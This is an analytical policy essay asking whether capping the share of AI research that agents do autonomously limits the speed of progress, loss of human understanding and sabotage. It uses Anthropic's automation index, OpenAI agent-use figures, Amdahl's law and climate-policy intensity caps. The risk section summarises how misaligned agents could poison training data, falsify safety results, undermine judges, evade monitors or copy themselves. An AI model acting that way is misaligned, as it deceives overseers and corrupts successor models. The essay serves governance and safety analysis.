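# Whether a percentage cap on autonomous AI research tracks the underlying risk

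## What a percentage cap limits and which dangers it is meant to prevent

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produces new AI models, which includes collecting data, writing training code, running experiments, training models and testing the results. Frontier companies now give a growing share of this work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks by running code, reading the output and choosing what to do next. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes agents that delegate hours of work to other agents.

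If the trend goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, traces the idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic writes that it has not reached this point, and that reaching it is not inevitable but could happen sooner than most institutions are ready for.

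One possible response is a percentage cap, which would limit AI agents to a fixed share of a developer's AI research when working without human direction. No law or published proposal appears to set such a percentage. The design is still under discussion, and most of its terms are undecided.

### The autonomous share

Two definitions carry the rule. Autonomous work is research work that AI agents carry out without human direction. Human-led work is research work that people direct, whether or not AI helps with it. The autonomous share is then

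autonomous share = autonomous work ÷ (autonomous work + human-led work)

and a percentage cap is a rule that this share may not exceed a fixed percentage. A developer that completes 1,000 units of research in a month, 200 of them autonomous, has a share of 20%. Under a 20% cap it has used its whole allowance: one unit of autonomous work for every four that people direct. The units can be tasks, hours, computing power or decisions, and the same month of work may give a different share in each.

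A drafter would also have to define research, and safety work is hard to classify. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. The share was about 12% for AI-driven research. Soni reports for Reuters that the company called these figures conservative because it counted computing power as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. If those proportions are typical (one week at one company is weak evidence), agents devote a larger share of their computing power to safety than the research operation does as a whole, and a cap on all research would limit that safety work too. Exempting safety work would give developers a reason to label borderline projects as safety.

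### Three dangers

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful breakdown of the risks. It reports the results of a two-day workshop of 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking, and separates the risks of automating research from the risks of the rapid improvement that follows. For judging a cap, it helps to split the automation risks in two, because a developer can lose track of its own research even if none of its agents are misaligned. This makes three dangers in all.

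**Progress too fast for safeguards.** Clymer and colleagues describe two ways in which AI agents might improve AI quickly without much new hardware. Agents could refine the algorithms behind AI systems, which would make the agents better at refining algorithms. Or models could learn through a fixed, self-reinforcing mechanism, for instance by generating training data, learning from it and then generating better data. The researchers call both hypotheses speculative. If either holds, capabilities would change faster than developers can test new protections or governments can respond, a problem they call adaptation lag. When the paper appeared, the American and British government institutes that test AI models did so only before external release and had no way to track models that a company used internally. A government could therefore learn of a dangerous capability well after the company's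 agents had acquired it.

Speed also makes model theft more dangerous. A stolen model normally stays the same and becomes outdated, but a model that can improve itself may become dangerous months after it is stolen or copies itself out of the developer's servers.

People inside the industry share the worry about pace. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published the text of a statement warning that AI capabilities may come to advance faster than people can learn to understand or control the new systems. There is already some sign of acceleration. Outside reviewers estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A percentage cap would be meant to help by tying the pace of research to that of the people who direct most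 of it. A waiting period, during which a developer may not use a newly trained model to improve later ones, would address the same problem directly by giving people more time.

**People could lose understanding and control of AI development.** Competition pushes companies to delegate whatever agents can do more cheaply. Clymer and colleagues expect that, without countermeasures, this will weaken human oversight and make accidents, misuse and misalignment harder to spot. This can happen even if no agent has a hidden aim. Staff who no longer write the training code, choose the data or read the experimental logs gradually stop understanding why a model behaves as it does, and a rogue employee can hide misconduct more easily. Anthropic concedes the general point in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves*, which says that people may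 find it harder to follow what AI systems are doing, or to keep control of them, once models speed up their own development.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reads the record afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those a week, or one in 2,000, reach a human.

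These numbers show that people already see agent activity mainly through other software. They do not show that oversight is failing, since most flagged transcripts may well be harmless and the 50 are the ones the system ranks highest. People also have limited attention for checking what agents produce. According to The Decoder's summary of the company's earlier report on self-improvement, human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The case for a cap is that if people must direct, say, four-fifths of the research, enough of them should stay close enough to the work to understand it.

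**Misaligned agents shaping their successors.** An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. An ordinary misaligned agent can damage the task in front of it. One that works on AI research can damage the next model, and perhaps every model after that. Clymer and colleagues set out three forms of sabotage:

- An agent that generates training data could plant dangerous knowledge or goals in it.
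- An agent that runs safety experiments could falsify the results, or slip bugs into the code to delay them.
- An agent that helps apply a protection could quietly undermine it. Some training methods rely on one model to judge the outputs of another, and a sabotaging judge would simply fail to report harmful behaviour.

The paper also raises the possibility of an unauthorized internal deployment, in which agents take computing power meant for experiments and use it for their own ends, such as finding ways past the monitors, copying themselves to new machines, or searching for unknown security flaws. An agent that compromised the servers could do all this without the developer knowing what code its machines were running.

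A cap would presumably reduce the risk of sabotage by limiting how much research AI agents do alone, giving them fewer chances to tamper with a successor unobserved. The amount of protection depends heavily on which research they do alone, and the percentage doesn't specify that.

### What researchers have asked for so far

None of the remedies in Clymer and colleagues is a percentage. The paper proposes four safeguards and attaches them to two thresholds.

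A developer reaches the earlier threshold when agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test compares productivity losses rather than measuring the agents' share of the work. A developer has crossed the threshold if losing its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By that point, according to the paper, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe, even where agents do the work. They should also have tools that detect agents egregiously misusing computing power, for example on unauthorized training runs. Both safeguards have to withstand agents that try to subvert them, unless the developer has strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

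Agents cross the later threshold if they can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly (within a year, for example), with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The paper asks that, before agents cross this threshold, developers rapidly disclose to their home governments any potentially catastrophic risk that AI-accelerated research turns up, and secure their software against theft by outsiders, insiders and the AI systems themselves. It allows that agents may never cross the threshold.

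So the remedies for lost understanding and sabotage are knowledge and detection, and the remedies for speed are disclosure and security. All four would apply equally to a developer whose agents did 5% of its research and one whose agents did 95%, provided the agents were capable enough. Comparing the loss of a developer's agents with the loss of its staff also differs from measuring the agents' share of the work. Agents that do only a tenth of the tasks might be harder to give up than half the staff if nobody else can do those tasks.

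The paper uses something close to a share as a warning sign. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers track how much code agents produce autonomously, how long the tasks are that agents can complete, and how useful technical staff say the agents are, and that developers tighten controls step by step as automation advances. A rising percentage is then a signal for a company to strengthen its protections. A cap would turn the same kind of number into a ceiling, which is a much more demanding use. Clymer and colleagues describe even their own thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

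The closest thing to a limit is a red line proposed in 2024 by scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including Turing Award recipients. As Clymer and colleagues restate it, an AI system should be able to improve itself or another system only if people explicitly approve the step and help with it. This is stricter than a percentage cap in one respect, because it applies to every act of improvement. Taken literally, it sets a cap of zero on autonomous research that improves a model, whereas a 20% cap would allow a fifth of the research to proceed without human direction.

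The 2024 statement's line may be looser in another respect because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, the statement left open what counts as meaningful approval. If a manager's signature on a week-long research plan is enough, and someone helps along the way, agents could do nearly all the work without crossing the line. A percentage cap has the same problem, because someone has to decide whether a person is directing the work or is merely nearby. The best available evidence on how much that decision matters comes from Anthropic.

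### How one company can report 0%, 26% or over 90%

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements for public reporting: how much AI R&D the AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. The first measurement is a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index.

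The index rests on a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, and O\*NET is the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI wanted the equivalent for a frontier laboratory. Its researchers listed over sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each one:

- Level 0: nobody uses AI for the task, or it adds nothing.
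- Level 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for lookups or polishing text.
- Level 2, "assists": AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- Level 3, "collaborates": AI does large chunks under close human direction, and a person makes the calls and stitches the pieces together.
- Level 4, "leads": AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
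- Level 5, "autonomous": AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic applied this scale to its own work. The fullest press account of the procedure is *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It then grouped these into 542 task nodes at several levels of detail, 378 of them in the finest categories. Claude investigated how staff and agents carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then judged the automation level.

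For August 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work. AI at least collaborates on more than 90%, a figure that includes the 26%, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Work at exactly level 3 must therefore make up more than 64% of the total. The company reported no work at level 5, saying Claude was "not operating fully autonomously for any measured subset" of the research. According to Mint, an AI system at that level would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without a person.

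If a regulator had imposed a 20% cap and Anthropic reported its share from this index, whether Anthropic was under the cap would depend on which levels count.

| Work that counts toward the share | Share in August 2026 | Position under a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5 only | 0% | Within the cap, whole allowance unused |
| Level 4 and above | 26% | Over by 6 percentage points |
| Level 3 and above | More than 90% | Over by more than 70 percentage points |

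Under the definition of autonomous work given earlier, level 3 should not count, because a person closely directs the work. A loosely worded rule about research "performed by AI" would still include it, and would forbid the way the company now does most of its research. The main dispute is over level 4. A person requests, watches and approves the work, which resembles direction, but may understand little of how the agent reached the result. The cap is supposed to preserve that understanding, among other things.

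The choice of levels also affects when a cap starts to bind. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work Claude leads was under 1% in February 2026. A 20% cap on levels 4 and 5 would have started to bind within six months, while the share counted under a 20% cap on level 5 alone would not have changed.

A cap that relied on such an index would have two further weaknesses. First, the boundary between levels is unclear, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". A developer over its limit could ask staff to give agents more detailed instructions, so that level 4 work became level 3 work. That might restore real human direction, as the cap intends, or it might only add a few lines to a prompt, and an inspector could have trouble telling which. Second, the list of tasks will change. Epoch AI gives the example of the memo that summarizes key takeaways, which human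 researchers need and agents may not. If such tasks drop out of the human work being counted, the autonomous share rises even though agents are doing nothing new.

The other weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to investigate the tasks and grade them. This seems reasonable for a voluntary snapshot, and is probably the only practical way to get through 15,000 tasks, but it would be a poor basis for a legal limit, where the grade decides whether the company may continue. Clymer and colleagues say developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems, and a model that grades the autonomy of its own family is close to the case they have in mind. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who would monitor metrics such as these. According to Engadget, it also believes that any frontier developer could reproduce the index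 from its own data with third-party validation.

### A two-part test for the cap

Better auditing and a firmer definition could fix much of this. But even if a regulator could measure the autonomous share at every developer without error, it would still be an open question whether the share is worth limiting. The answer depends, for each danger, on whether the share rises when the danger does, and whether a rule that holds the share down also keeps the danger down.

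A quantity can rise with a danger even if limiting it would not reduce that danger. The number of fire engines on a street is a fair gauge of the size of the fire, but limiting fire engines would not make fires smaller. Conversely, a strict enough limit might suppress a danger even though the quantity gave little warning of it beforehand. A regulator who wants an alarm needs a quantity that rises with the danger. A cap is a restraint, so it works only if holding down the share of autonomous research also holds down the danger, and it fails if the danger can keep growing while the developer complies.

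## Calculate how much autonomous work a fixed share allows as output grows

A percentage cap limits the autonomous share of a developer's research, so the amount of autonomous work can grow as total research grows. Critics conclude that the cap does not limit autonomous work at all, but simple algebra shows that this is true only under one condition.

Call autonomous work A, human-led work H and the cap c. The rule requires

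A ÷ (A + H) ≤ c

Multiplying both sides by (A + H) gives A ≤ cA + cH. Moving cA to the left gives A(1 − c) ≤ cH, and dividing by (1 − c) gives the most autonomous work the rule permits:

A = H × c/(1 − c)

So the cap allows c/(1 − c) units of autonomous work for each unit of human-led work. The regulator sets that rate, but the total allowed also depends on how much human-led work the developer does.

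| Cap | c/(1 − c) | Autonomous units allowed alongside 900 human-led units |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 100 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 300 |
| 50% | 1 | 900 |
| 90% | 9 | 8,100 |
| 99% | 99 | 89,100 |

The rate climbs steeply as the cap approaches 100%. For this developer, raising the cap from 25% to 26% adds about 16 units to the allowance, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 45,000. Measurement errors also matter more at high shares. An auditor who reads 98% when the true share is 99% has missed half of the autonomous work. Because the ratings behind Anthropic's index are so subjective, nobody can currently measure a share precisely enough to enforce a cap that high.

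### A developer under a 25% cap

Suppose a developer does 900 units of human-led work a month. A 25% cap allows it 300 autonomous units, for a total of 1,200. Now suppose that AI assistance triples the developer's human-led output each year, and that the developer always uses its full allowance.

| | Human-led units a month | Autonomous units allowed | Total | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
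| Start | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 25% |
| After one year | 2,700 | 900 | 3,600 | 25% |
| After two years | 8,100 | 2,700 | 10,800 | 25% |

After two years, the agents may do more than twice as much research without direction as all the company's people and agents did in total at the start. An inspector who checked only the share would not detect this increase.

If human-led work stays at 900 units, though, the allowance stays at 300, no matter how cheap the agents become or how many the company could run. The company needs three more units of human-led work for each additional autonomous unit. In this case the cap acts as an absolute limit, and the objection fails.

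The percentage cap can be stricter than an absolute limit. If a third of the human-led work disappears, because staff leave or because the company replaces them with agents, H falls to 600 and the allowance falls to 200. A company with no human-led research could do no autonomous research, whereas a fixed ceiling of 300 units would let it dismiss every researcher and still do 300 units of autonomous work. Anyone whose main fear is a laboratory with no people in it therefore has a reason to prefer the percentage cap.

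The objection therefore holds only where human-led output can grow, and it can grow through hiring, AI assistance or more computing power. The formula treats these the same, but they affect oversight differently. Suppose 90 researchers direct the 900 units, ten each, and the autonomous share stays at 25%. The 300 autonomous units then come to 3.3 per researcher. If the company triples its staff, the allowance rises to 900, but there are now 270 researchers, so the figure is still 3.3. If AI assistance instead triples what each person directs each year, the same 90 people have ten autonomous units each to oversee after one year and 30 each after two. Extra computing power that lets each researcher run more experiments has the same effect.

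A cap meant to keep people close to the research therefore works reasonably well when growth comes from hiring, but poorly when it comes from the other two sources.

### Which kind of growth is happening

Most of the 2026 evidence points to AI assistance. The fullest figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, and a November update under the same main title. Both value researchers' use of coding agents in dollars, at the prices an outside customer would pay. Willison (2026) read approximate values for the first half of the year off OpenAI's chart, and Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, gives the September figures.

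| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| February | Near $0 | |
| April | About $50 | |
| June | About $150 | |
| Mid-August | More than $600 | More than $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The median roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October.

Agents' running time rose as well. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports a rise from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates the start of that rise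 to May. The 5.7 figure counts calendar days, so it is not directly comparable with the 3.1. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

All of this measures what goes into research. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions against reading 3.1 agent-workdays as three extra researchers, since the figure counts running time and an agent can run all night without achieving anything. *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, in The Free Press Journal, reports the most dramatic number, a 124-fold rise since December in agent output for the typical OpenAI researcher, but that rise starts from a base close to zero. The formula depends on how much more finished research people now direct, and there is less evidence on that.

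Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job, so total research output must have grown by less than the amount of code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the overall gain by assuming that each new line is as good and as concise as the old ones. Under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. He presents this as his own opinion, says that colleagues at METR disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

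OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The 40% figure is a little below the half that Clymer and colleagues use for their earlier threshold. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, 60% of the team with agents does as much as the full team without them, so the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. People answering a hypothetical question about losing colleagues may not be very accurate, but the result is similar to Kwa's. Anthropic staff gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls, up to 12 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and a faster individual does not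 make the whole company faster by the same factor.

The claim that human-led output has doubled since 2024 is thus easier to defend than the claim that it triples every year. If output doubled each year, the allowance in the example would grow more slowly, from 300 to 600 to 1,200 units, but the cap would still do nothing to stop that growth.

So far, most of this growth seems to belong on the human-led side. Anthropic staff told METR that the company's research advances mainly with AI help and not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Under the definitions used here, such work raises H and therefore the allowance.

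Computing power is growing too. OpenAI recorded more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. It links the rise to its coding agents but notes that its available computing power has also grown significantly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80% of the recent acceleration at that company to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Computing power may still add to the allowance, because even steady growth in it raises human-led output.

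Hiring seems to matter least, though companies publish little about it. OpenAI's documented workweeks on safety and alignment, the research area with the largest absolute increase, rose by 77% between January and September. Some of that increase came from new hires, and some came from researchers who transferred from other work, which doesn't add to the company's total. By comparison, agent running time per researcher rose elevenfold in about five months.

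### The unit can reverse the result

A regulator could try to block this growth by counting human-led work in human hours only. AI assistance would then add nothing to H, and only longer hours or more staff could raise the allowance.

Such a rule might be severe if the regulator counted all agent running time as autonomous. At OpenAI's August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, the autonomous share would be 3.1 ÷ 4.1, or about 76%. A 25% cap would allow a third of an agent-workday per human workday, and OpenAI was using more than nine times that. To comply, it would have had to stop most of its agents, including those that researchers were actively directing.

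If the regulator counts directed agent time as human-led, the same company can do a lot of autonomous work under the cap. Suppose it has 900 human workdays a month, each with 3.1 agent-workdays under close direction. Human-led work is then 900 + 2,790 = 3,690 workdays, and a 25% cap allows 1,230 undirected agent-workdays. Every three additional directed agent-workdays allow one more undirected one, so a developer at its limit would have a reason to run more directed agents than it needs.

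It isn't clear which count is better. Counting human hours ties the allowance to people, which the case for oversight requires, but it penalizes a researcher for using an agent as a tool. Counting output avoids that penalty, but the allowance then grows whenever the tools improve.

### What climate policy adds

Regulators have faced the same choice between an amount and a proportion when limiting carbon dioxide. An absolute limit caps total tonnes, while an intensity limit caps tonnes per unit of output, usually gross domestic product (GDP), so the permitted tonnage is that rate multiplied by output. A percentage cap works like an intensity limit, with human-led work in place of GDP. It permits autonomous work of up to c/(1 − c) times the amount of human-led work.

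*Absolute versus intensity-based emission caps* (Ellerman and Sue Wing, 2003) describes the properties of both forms without recommending either, and notes that intensity limits are much more common in environmental regulation. Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song later showed in *Absolute vs. Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control* that the two are identical when the future is certain. A regulator who knows that output will be 100 units can allow 90 tonnes, or 0.9 tonnes per unit, and get the same result. The chapter *Absolute versus Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control* acknowledges that this may look trivial but finds that it is much misunderstood in policy circles.

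The same holds for AI research. A regulator who knew that human-led output would triple each year, and who wanted to hold autonomous work at 300 units, could do so by lowering the percentage cap from 25% to 10% after one year (300 out of 3,000) and to about 3.6% after two (300 out of 8,400). A percentage cap therefore becomes lax when the regulator fixes it and then underestimates growth, not because it is a percentage.

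Uncertainty is what separates the two forms. Here both limits aim at 90 tonnes and expect output of 100:

| Actual output | Tonnes allowed under the absolute limit | Tonnes allowed under the intensity limit |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 72 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 120 | 90 | 108 |

Under the absolute limit, the regulator knows the maximum emissions but not the cost of compliance, because an unexpected boom makes the same 90 tonnes much harder to meet. The intensity limit keeps the cost steadier but leaves emissions uncertain. It is also the tighter of the two in a slump, just as the percentage cap is when human-led work shrinks.

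Some economists favour the second arrangement. Pizer (2005), in *The case for intensity targets*, defended the general idea after the Bush administration proposed in 2002 to cut American emissions per dollar of GDP by 18% over a decade. He worried that absolute limits in a growing economy soon lead to high and rising costs, until carbon-free technologies are fully developed and in use. He added that absolute limits also seem to lock in existing inequalities for developing countries, which makes those countries unlikely to join. The drawback of an intensity target is that emissions can still rise. With an 18% cut in intensity, they rise if the economy grows by more than about 22% over the decade, since 1 ÷ 0.82 is roughly 1.22.

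Both of Pizer's arguments carry over to AI to some extent. Few people could have forecast OpenAI's agent use in 2026. If a regulator had frozen agent running time per researcher at its May level, OpenAI would have had to cut its October use by about 91%, whether or not that use was dangerous. A limit that produces shocks of this size invites lobbying and exemptions. And an absolute limit based on what each developer does today would favour the companies that are already large, while a percentage treats a newcomer and an incumbent alike. (A single ceiling for every developer would avoid that particular unfairness.)

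### Where the comparison fails

Climate regulators want GDP to grow, and an intensity limit lets emissions rise with it partly so that people can have higher incomes. A percentage cap likewise lets autonomous work rise with total AI research, but the pace of that research is one of the dangers the cap is meant to prevent. A growing allowance is therefore much harder to defend for AI research than for emissions.

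Under a percentage cap, autonomous work can also help raise its own allowance. Suppose this year's 300 autonomous units produce a better coding agent, which lets researchers direct 10% more work. Human-led output then rises from 900 to 990 units, and the allowance rises from 300 to 330. Burning fuel also supports economic growth, but the emissions themselves do not improve next year's factories.

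The biggest difference is that a unit of autonomous research has no fixed effect. A tonne of carbon dioxide released next year will trap about as much heat as a tonne released this year. Economists' estimates of the damage from an extra tonne rise over time, but slowly, so a regulator who limits tonnage knows roughly how much harm that avoids. A unit of autonomous research may be an agent watching a training run for faults this year and an agent redesigning the training method in two years. If a developer's human-led work never grows and its allowance stays at 300 units, the developer could still become more dangerous within that allowance as its agents improve.

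## Check whether the share limits the speed of AI progress

The strongest defence of the percentage cap is that better agents do not automatically make research faster. If people must do part of every project themselves, no project can finish until they have done it, however good the agents are at the rest.

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days. Agents then take over the tasks that used to fill 25 of those days, and do them instantly and at no cost. The people still need 75 days for the rest, so the project runs 100 ÷ 75 = 1.33 times as fast as before. In general, if agents automate a share s of a fixed set of tasks and people do the others at their old speed, then

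speed-up ≤ 1/(1 − s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can run in parallel. The maximum speedup is 1.33 times at a share of 25%, 2 times at 50% and 10 times at 90%, and there is no limit only at 100%. The formula for permitted work gives the same result for a 25% cap, under which 900 human-led units allow 1,200 units in total, or 1.33 times 900.

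On these assumptions, a cap on the share limits speed no matter how capable the agents are, so the critics' complaint that it ignores capability doesn't apply to speed. Even if an agent works a million times faster than a person, the project still takes at least 75 days. That should appeal to a regulator who fears runaway progress and can't reliably forecast next year's agents.

### People get faster too

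The weak assumption is that people do their 75 days of work at the old speed. They use AI as well, and a percentage cap doesn't restrict that. If AI assistance makes people h times faster at the tasks they still direct, the ceiling becomes

speed-up ≤ h/(1 − s)

With h = 5, the 75 days shrink to 15, and the project runs 6.7 times as fast at a share of 25%.

| Autonomous share | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 5 | h = 10 |
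|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 13 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |

A developer that allows no autonomous work, but whose people work five times as fast with AI help, has a higher ceiling on its research speed than one with half its work autonomous and people working twice as fast. So even a cap of 0% would not limit the speed of research. A 25% cap guarantees that autonomous work multiplies the speed by no more than 1.33, but the regulator also needs to know h to work out the final speed.

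The previous section gave two uncertain estimates of h, about 1.7 from OpenAI's survey of its staff and more than 2 from Kwa. Under a 25% cap, they would put the ceiling at about 2.3 to 2.7 times the speed of research without AI, or a little higher.

The actual speed-up is probably lower, because some research time is spent waiting for experiments such as training runs, and faster work by people or agents doesn't shorten that wait. Suppose waiting takes up 20 of the project's 100 days, agents take over another 25, and people do the remaining 55 days of work five times as fast, in 11 days. The project then takes 31 days and runs 3.2 times as fast, not 6.7. Even if people and agents became infinitely fast, the 20 days of waiting would limit the speed-up to 5 times. A shortage of computing power could therefore limit progress more than a cap would, although the developer can buy more computing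 power.

### Three features, of which the cap fixes one at most

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Jones, gives a more general account that treats any field of research as a large set of tasks. In its model, AI's effect on the pace of research depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are.

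A bottleneck is strong when high output on one task can't make up for low output on another. Jones measures this with a parameter θ, which is always negative. As θ falls towards minus infinity, progress comes to depend entirely on the task furthest behind. At θ = −1, lagging tasks still hold back the whole project, but high output on other tasks helps a little.

Jones then asks how a research team with a fixed budget should divide its spending between machines and people to make the fastest progress. Let C be the number of times more output that a dollar buys from machines than from people on the automated tasks. At θ = −1, his growth equation reduces to

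speed-up = 1 ÷ (s/√C + 1 − s)²

| Share of tasks automated | Machines 4 times as cost-effective | Machines 100 times as cost-effective | Machines free | Machines free, absolute bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 28 | 100 | 10 |

The last column repeats the simple bound, which is the maximum speedup only when bottlenecks are absolute. With looser bottlenecks, automating a quarter of the tasks could make research up to 1.8 times as fast, and automating nine-tenths could make it up to 100 times as fast.

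Some of this favours the cap. At a share of 25%, improving the machines from 4 to 100 times as cost-effective raises the speed-up only from 1.3 to 1.7, and making them free adds almost nothing more. At 90%, the same two improvements raise it from 3.3 to 28 and then to 100. Jones proves more generally that, in the short run, a 1% rise in machine productivity speeds up progress by a percentage equal to machines' share of research spending. That share never exceeds the share of tasks they perform. So if a cap did hold the automated share at 25%, making the AI 1% more productive would speed up research by at most 0.25%.

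Whether loose bottlenecks weaken the cap depends on what the regulator counts. Anthropic's index rates kinds of task. If the regulator counts those, a developer may automate a quarter of the kinds of work it does and let agents run without limit on that quarter, for instance by doing a thousand small experiments where people would have chosen ten. The ceiling is then 1.8. If the regulator instead counts the volume of finished work, every extra experiment uses up some of the allowance, and the ceiling returns to 1.33 whatever the value of θ. (Progress in Jones's equation is a type of average of the output on each task that never exceeds the ordinary average, which a cap on volume holds to H/(1 − c).) Volume is clearly the better measure for controlling speed, provided someone can find a unit that means the same thing for every task.

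A more awkward problem is that the share depends on what counts as one task, which Jones leaves open. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a training script, reads it and corrects two lines. That could be one task directed by a person, or two tasks, the first of which a machine has done. AI assistance is in large part the automation of smaller tasks within a job that a person still runs. A cap on autonomous work would count the whole job as human-led, so a developer could comply fully while the machines' share in Jones's sense rose far above 25%. The cap would then fix none of his three features. It also would not limit the research budget, and in his equation the rate of progress is proportional to that budget.

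### When each improvement speeds up the next

The analysis so far covers only a one-off gain, in which research runs at twice or five times its old pace and stays there. The greater fear is that faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research further.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, sets out the condition for this in a simplified case. AI systems do all of the research and the stock of computer chips stays fixed, so all progress has to come from software, such as better training methods, architectures and data. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

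Suppose, for illustration, that software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips supply twice the research effort. If the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much effort as the last one, it takes 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7 times as long. If that pattern continues, the doubling after that takes about half as long as the first, and progress accelerates. If the next doubling instead needs three times the effort, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

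To find out which case is closer to reality, Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. They estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between two trends: the computing power needed for training halves roughly every eight months, and the cost of running a model halves roughly every four. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, each doubling of effort has produced more than one doubling of software efficiency, which is the accelerating case.

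Fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new generation of models can take months. In its report, Forethought takes both obstacles seriously but finds plausible ways around them, since better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need. It expects the obstacles to slow an acceleration in AI progress without necessarily preventing it.

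Eth and Davidson state their condition for an autonomous share of 100%. Under a 25% cap on volume, doubling software efficiency no longer doubles the research effort, because agents may do more only if people do more. The result then depends on how much each doubling of efficiency speeds people up.

We still assume that each doubling needs 1.4 times the effort of the last. If twice-as-good software makes people 1.2 times as productive, the next doubling takes 1.4 ÷ 1.2 = 1.17 times as long, and progress slows down. With the same technology, progress would have kept accelerating if agents had been free to do everything, so in this case the cap does what its supporters want. But if twice-as-good software makes people 1.6 times as productive, the next doubling takes 0.88 times as long, and progress accelerates even though the autonomous share stays at 25%.

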